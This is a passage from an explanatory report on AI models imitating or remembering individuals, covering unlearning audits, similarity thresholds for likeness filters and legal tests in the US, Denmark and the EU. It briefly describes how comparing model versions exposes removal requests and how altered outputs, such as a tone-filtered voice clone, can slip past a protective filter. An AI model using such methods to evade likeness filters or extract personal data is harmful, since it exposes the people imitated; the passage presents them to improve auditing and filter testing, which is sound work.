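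### What a comparison of the two models can reveal

Comparing the models from before and after a removal can expose the person who asked for it. Suppose someone has both versions of a language model and measures their loss on sentences about 1,000 people. For nearly everyone, the loss changes by less than 0.1, but for Mara it rises from 2.1 to 3.4. The observer can infer that the original model had learned about her and that she probably asked the developer to remove her. Either version alone might not have revealed this. The risk is greatest for open models, because people who downloaded the old version can keep it and compare it with the new one.

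This creates a conflict, because an auditor looks for the same difference. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) defines auditability as how well a comparison of the two models separates removed data from retained data, and acknowledges that a clear signal could reveal which data was used in training. None of the eleven unlearning methods it tested did well on all four criteria: forgetting, preserving the model's other abilities, resisting membership inference and being auditable.

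The paper proposes giving auditors and the public different access. One component, GapWiden, trains the model further after unlearning so that an auditor with internal access can clearly separate the removed data from the rest. Another, GapVeil, hides the difference in the model's public answers. The paper reports near-ideal auditability with little leakage.

The arrangement protects Mara from curious outsiders, but it also prevents her from checking the removal herself, so she would have to rely on an auditor. Because GapWiden adds the signal through extra training, a clear separation might show only that the developer ran that training on the right data. The auditor would still need a relearning test, or a comparison with a retrained model, to find out whether the information was gone.

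## Which thresholds matter, in numbers and in law

To judge whether a model imitates Mara, or whether a developer has removed her from it, someone has to set a limit on resemblance or recall. The limit could apply to any of four quantities: the number of training items showing a person, the similarity score of an output, the rate of recognisable outputs, or the likelihood of extracting personal data. The main laws and bills on likeness and privacy give no figure for any of these. They use phrases such as "readily identifiable" and leave courts to decide what evidence is enough.

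### Four limits and who would use them

Before training starts, a developer can use the number of training items per person to decide whose pictures to remove or which names to test afterwards. Verma and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred captioned pictures works for this if the developer leaves a wide margin for counting errors, for example by testing every name with more than 100 pictures. A limit on training recordings would do little to prevent voice cloning, because an impostor can supply the recording.

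The similarity score applies to a single output. A service could use it to decide whether to block a generated portrait, and an expert witness could use it to support Mara's claim that a recording imitates her. Either would need to state which recogniser produced the score and what scores it gives to genuine samples and to strangers.

An auditor could use the rate of recognisable outputs to decide whether a removal has worked or whether a service is ready for release. The acceptable rate depends on how many times people will try. If one in 10,000 prompts naming Mara produces her face, a curious user will probably never see it, but someone who automates a million prompts will get about 100 images of her.

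The likelihood of extracting personal data matters to privacy regulators and to companies' lawyers, who have to decide whether a model itself contains personal data. It measures recall of training data and has no direct bearing on imitation. Kim and colleagues retrained VoiceBox without ten speakers' recordings, so the retrained model cannot have stored them, yet it still clones those speakers' voices.

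### Choosing a similarity threshold from the costs of errors

Suppose an image service compares every portrait it generates with photographs of Mara and blocks those that score above a threshold. It can make two errors. It can miss a likeness of her, or it can block a portrait of someone else. The best threshold minimises

total cost = likenesses missed × cost of a miss + other portraits blocked × cost of a wrong block.

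In an invented example, the service generates 100,000 portraits, and people would recognise Mara in 100 of them. The scores of those 100 follow a bell curve with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The other 99,900 average 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors, counting each wrong block as 1 and each miss as 1, 50 or 200.

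| Threshold | False match rate | Likenesses missed | Others blocked | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 50 | Miss costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 1 in 100 | 5 | 999 | 1,004 | 1,249 | 1,999 |
| 0.30 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 100 | 115 | 850 | 3,100 |
| 0.43 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 62 | 0 | 62 | 3,100 | 12,400 |

Tightening the false match rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million raises the number of recognisable likenesses that pass from 15 to 62. The strictest of the three settings is best only if a missed likeness is no more than about twice as bad as a wrongly blocked portrait. If the missed likeness could be a sexual image of Mara, the loosest setting may be best, even though it blocks 999 harmless pictures.

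The service need not choose among three settings. The cost is lowest if it blocks a portrait whenever

probability of the score among likenesses / probability of the score among other portraits ≥ (cost of a wrong block / cost of a miss) × (other portraits / likenesses).

If a miss is weighted 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the right-hand side is (1/50) × (99,900/100), or about 20. The scores reach that ratio at about 0.28, which is the best threshold for this case. One threshold should not apply to every request, because the second factor depends on how many of the portraits look like Mara. If a prompt contains her name, perhaps half of them will. The required ratio then falls to 1/50 and the threshold to about 0.12.

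How serious each kind of error is remains a matter of judgement. Wrong blocks annoy the service's customers, while missed likenesses harm Mara, so a company that chooses the threshold alone has a reason to set it too high.

### Access control and protection from imitation

At a border gate, a false match lets an impostor through, while a wrongly rejected traveller can try again or see an officer. The operator therefore wants a very low false match rate, such as the one in a million that NIST uses by default. In a filter that protects Mara, a match triggers a block, so the dangerous error is a false non-match, which lets an image of her through. A developer who keeps a face recogniser's security setting in this filter reduces false matches but makes false non-matches more likely.

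Verma and colleagues' results suggest that a filter set at their cut-off of 0.46 would let through many portraits of politicians above the imitation threshold. These portraits scored only 0.26 on average, but the human ratings of celebrities suggest that people would recognise some of them.

The two systems also face different attacks. An impostor at a gate tries to score high against Mara's photograph, while someone evading a filter wants an output that scores low but still looks or sounds like her to people. For voices, applying the simple tone filter that Carbonneau and colleagues tested might be enough to achieve this. A developer should therefore test a protective filter on altered and imperfect likenesses that people recognise, as well as on pairs of genuine photographs or recordings.

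A looser threshold also blocks more people who resemble Mara, including her sister. The service could ask a person to review borderline cases or let users show that they have permission to use the face.

### Whether a low image count should weigh against a claim

Verma and colleagues propose using their imitation threshold as evidence in legal disputes. They argue that if the training data contain fewer pictures of Mara than the threshold, her claim that the model infringes copyright or violates her privacy is less likely to be true.

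The proposal has some merit because a developer can count captioned pictures without generating anything, and people with more pictures tend to get better likenesses. In ratings of 40 celebrities, half of them below the threshold, the count correctly predicted whether the likeness was successful in 33 cases. If the seven errors split about evenly between the two halves, the odds of a successful likeness were about one to one across all 40 and one to five among the 20 below the threshold. This difference would help in deciding which of many untested claims to investigate first.

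The count is much less useful once someone has tested the model. If Mara's expert has prompted it with her name 1,000 times and a panel recognises her in 300 of the portraits, those portraits are recognisable even if the count is low. A low count might only mean that the developer had counted badly. A defendant could have used Thandiwe Newton's count of 172 pictures against her, although it missed thousands captioned with an earlier spelling of her name. In a dispute, the developer would often be the only party able to search the training data, and would have little reason to look hard for aliases.

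Even an accurate count would have to be compared with a threshold, and the published thresholds are group averages for a few old models. A court would need an estimate of the threshold for the model in dispute, based on people whose pictures and captions resemble Mara's. Few developers are likely to have that estimate.

Fine-tuning or reference photographs can produce a likeness of Mara even if the original training data contained few or no pictures of her. The number of pictures may still help a court decide who is responsible for such a likeness. If the developer can show that there were none, the likeness probably came from something a user supplied.

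The proposal also fits copyright claims poorly. Copyright in a photograph protects that photograph, so the relevant facts are whether the developer copied it and whether the model reproduces it. A developer can copy a picture once without the model learning to draw the person in it, and a model can memorize one heavily duplicated portrait of someone it cannot draw in any other pose. Verma and colleagues distinguish imitation from memorization, and their threshold measures only imitation.

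A low count therefore deserves some weight when nobody has tested the model and very little when the model has produced a recognisable output, but it should never be a complete defence.

### "Readily identifiable" in American law

The U.S. Senate bill *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every person the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. It defines a replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". A replica must be both realistic and identifiable, which would exclude an unrealistic cartoon of Mara, even if it were easy to identify, and a photorealistic portrait that is hard to identify as Mara.

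The bill does not define "readily identifiable" or specify who must be able to identify the person. Mara's mother, a listener to her podcast and a stranger holding her photograph could all disagree. For a private person, the choice of who assesses the likeness may decide the case, because most of the public would not recognise even a perfect one.

Liability falls mainly on people who publish a replica. A company that offers a tool is liable only if the tool is primarily designed to replicate specific people without authorisation, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed for that use. The rule probably wouldn't cover a general voice-cloning model, however well it clones Mara, but it could cover an adapter trained on her podcast and advertised under her name. A developer's liability would therefore depend much less on the model's scores on imitation tests than on what the developer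 designed and marketed it to do.

Publishers who are not online platforms are liable only if they also know that the replica is unauthorised, or deliberately avoid knowing. A platform that hosts other people's uploads normally becomes liable only after it receives a formal notice. The exceptions include news, satire, parody and fleeting uses, but none applies to sexually explicit replicas.

The bill also contains something close to an operating point. As introduced, it required platforms that host users' uploads to remove later copies matching the "digital fingerprint" of a replica they had been notified about. The committee's version keeps the definition of a fingerprint, which requires that a false match be practically impossible. This protects other users' uploads from wrongful removal, but it limits matches to copies of the same material. A new sentence in Mara's cloned voice would have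 a different fingerprint.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June 2026 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). In August, the legal blog Byte Back (2026) still described it as a possible change to the law, and it does not appear to have been enacted since. According to the blog, eight states have their own laws on AI-generated replicas, and these laws vary in whom they protect.

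One of them, Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Tennessee General Assembly, *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, 2024), defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. Mara would not have to prove that anyone trained a model on her recordings. The word "attributable" suggests that the sound should point to her rather than to several people with similar voices. Barrington and colleagues' listening test comes close to measuring this, because it compared clones with the most similar-sounding strangers as well as with the real speakers.

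The Tennessee law also covers tools. Manatt's *Tennessee's ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals' Voices* quotes a clause on software whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. As in the Senate bill, the provider must know that the use is unauthorised.

### Likelihood of confusion in Denmark

The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025) would forbid anyone to make available to the public, without consent, "realistic" digital imitations of a person's physical characteristics, including appearance, voice and movements. According to the ministry's comments, an imitation is realistic if it is likely to be confused with a genuine depiction of the person. Adding discreet fangs or elven ears might not prevent confusion, but neon green skin and pink eyes probably would.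 The act would not cover a digital portrait that looks like a painting.

A clear statement that an imitation is artificial would usually also take it outside the ban. Adding a label could therefore make the same picture of Mara lawful without changing its similarity score. To test for confusion, researchers have to show people the picture as the public would see it, with its caption and surroundings, and find out both whether they think it shows Mara and whether they think it is genuine.

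The draft does not require intent, and it provides for compensation instead of criminal penalties. It exempts satire, parody and social criticism unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously threatens other people's rights or interests.

The ministry originally planned for the law to take effect on 1 July 2026. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, instead introduced the bill in parliament on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the new year. It was therefore not yet in force in early December. The bill may differ in detail from the earlier draft, but Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the same exemption for satire and the same limit on it.

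Cyprus has already adopted a similar right. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* (2026), its parliament amended the copyright law in March 2026 to protect people against imitation through "deepfake products". The amendment uses the EU AI Act's definition of a deepfake, which covers content that resembles real people and would falsely appear genuine.

### Erasure and anonymity under the GDPR

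The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the personal data a company holds and uses, whether or not a model can imitate anyone. Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent or the company has used the data unlawfully. This right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. Staufer notes that a company typically has one month to comply, which it can extend by two months.

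This right is best known for its use with search engines. Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its results, and 84% come from private individuals. Google can grant a request by changing an entry in its index. A language model has no entry for Mara, because what it has learned about her is spread across its parameters. But her podcast files in a training collection are much easier to find and delete.

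Regulators have disagreed about whether the parameters themselves can contain personal data. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark argued that language models learn statistical relationships between tokens and do not store personal data. But the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (quoted in Staufer). A company has to assess whether someone could extract personal data by means they are reasonably likely to use. The board considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extraction is insignificant, but it gives no figure.

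The evidence on memorization supports the board's approach. Llama 3.1 70B also consists of statistical relationships between tokens, yet it can reproduce nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book from the opening words, so the form in which a model stores information does not determine whether anyone can extract it. However, the Hamburg view fits many private people better than celebrities. GPT-4o gave the right date of birth for only 4% of the ordinary participants who tested it, so an audit might find nothing stored about Mara.

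A numerical standard would have to account for repeated attempts. If a model reveals Mara's phone number in one of every 1,000 answers, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate would have to be below about one in 100,000. The person may also need a way to tell the right number from wrong ones in the other answers. A regulator would therefore need to specify how many attempts, what access and what background knowledge are reasonably likely.

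Staufer proposes treating a fact as personal data if it concerns an identifiable person and someone can recover it from the model by such means. WikiMem could then help identify what to erase, if the tester uses well-matched control names to rule out guesses. Deleting stored facts would not stop the model from guessing correctly about Mara's health, and she might still object to that.

The GDPR may also apply to an imitation itself. According to the Danish ministry's comments, an imitation of someone's voice or appearance can be personal data if that person can in practice be identified from it. A clone of Mara's voice could therefore count as her personal data even if the model that produced it stores nothing about her. Erasing the clone would not stop the model from making another from the same three-second sample.

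### What courts have relied on

The clearest ruling on memorization so far concerns song lyrics. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over nine well-known songs, and the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour on 11 November 2025. GEMA's evidence was that the chatbot produced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that storing them in this way was itself a reproduction under copyright law.

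Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* refers to token probabilities "often close to 100%" for the memorized text. Small differences near 100% matter a great deal. At 99% per token, a model reproduces a 50-token passage in about 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% at 90%. The court also rejected OpenAI's defence that an exception for text and data mining covered the stored lyrics, because keeping them in the model served no further analysis.

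The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics both in the model and in its answers, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). It dismissed only the claim closest to imitation, that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. OpenAI appealed, and the case summary lists the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* describes some of the reasoning as helpful and some as unconvincing, and predicts that the EU's highest court might eventually have to settle the question.

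A week earlier, the High Court in London had largely rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI. The court held that Stability's image model, Stable Diffusion, was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* notes that Getty seems not to have shown any clearly memorized, nearly identical output and had withdrawn its claim about training. The court later gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

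The two rulings rest on different laws and different evidence, so they don't establish that text models store works and image models don't. Carlini and colleagues extracted near-copies from Stable Diffusion, but so rarely that a claimant who tests a few pictures is unlikely to find one. With a text model, testing a few famous lyrics may be enough to find a copy.

*Lehrman v. Lovo* is closer to Mara's situation. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the voice-generation company Lovo in New York over clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge rejected the argument that new speech in a cloned voice infringes the copyright in the original recordings, since US copyright law does not protect a voice as such. He let claims under New York's civil rights and consumer protection laws continue. Because he was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, he assumed the actors'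 allegations were true and did not weigh evidence of how closely the clones matched their voices. The ruling supports claims based on likeness but does not set a similarity score or listening test for proving them.

### How the legal tests compare with the measurements

| Legal test | Closest measurement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill: highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person | Share of people who recognise the person in a realistic output | No rule on who must recognise them, or how many |
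| ELVIS Act: a sound readily identifiable and attributable to one person | Listening test that includes similar-sounding strangers | Most studies use listeners who do not know the speaker |
| Danish draft: likelihood of confusion with a genuine depiction | Share of people who believe that the output is genuine and shows the person | A label can change the result without changing the similarity score |
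| GDPR Article 17: personal data about the person | Search of the training data, and a test of stored facts with control names | Data may lack the person's name, and a correct answer may be a guess |
| EDPB opinion: insignificant likelihood of extraction | Extraction probability over a stated number of attempts | No agreed figure, and failed attempts prove little |
| Munich ruling: lyrics reproducibly contained in the model | Long exact copies from simple prompts | Copying does not show an ability to imitate |

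No row depends on the number of training items, and a similarity score alone would not satisfy any of them. For the likeness laws, the most relevant evidence would be people's judgements. Mara's expert could mix the disputed clip with genuine recordings of her and of similar-sounding strangers, then play them to one panel of people who know her and another of people who have just heard a sample of her voice. A recogniser's score could support the result, particularly if the expert had measured how often that recogniser agrees with listeners.

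The likeness rules in the table protect voice and appearance, not writing style. Copyright protects the text of Mara's reviews but generally not her style. If someone uses an imitation of her style to deceive her colleagues, laws on fraud or identity theft may apply. Denmark's criminal code already punishes anyone who improperly impersonates another person using information such as their name, so an email signed "Mara" could be an offense even if it sounded nothing like her.
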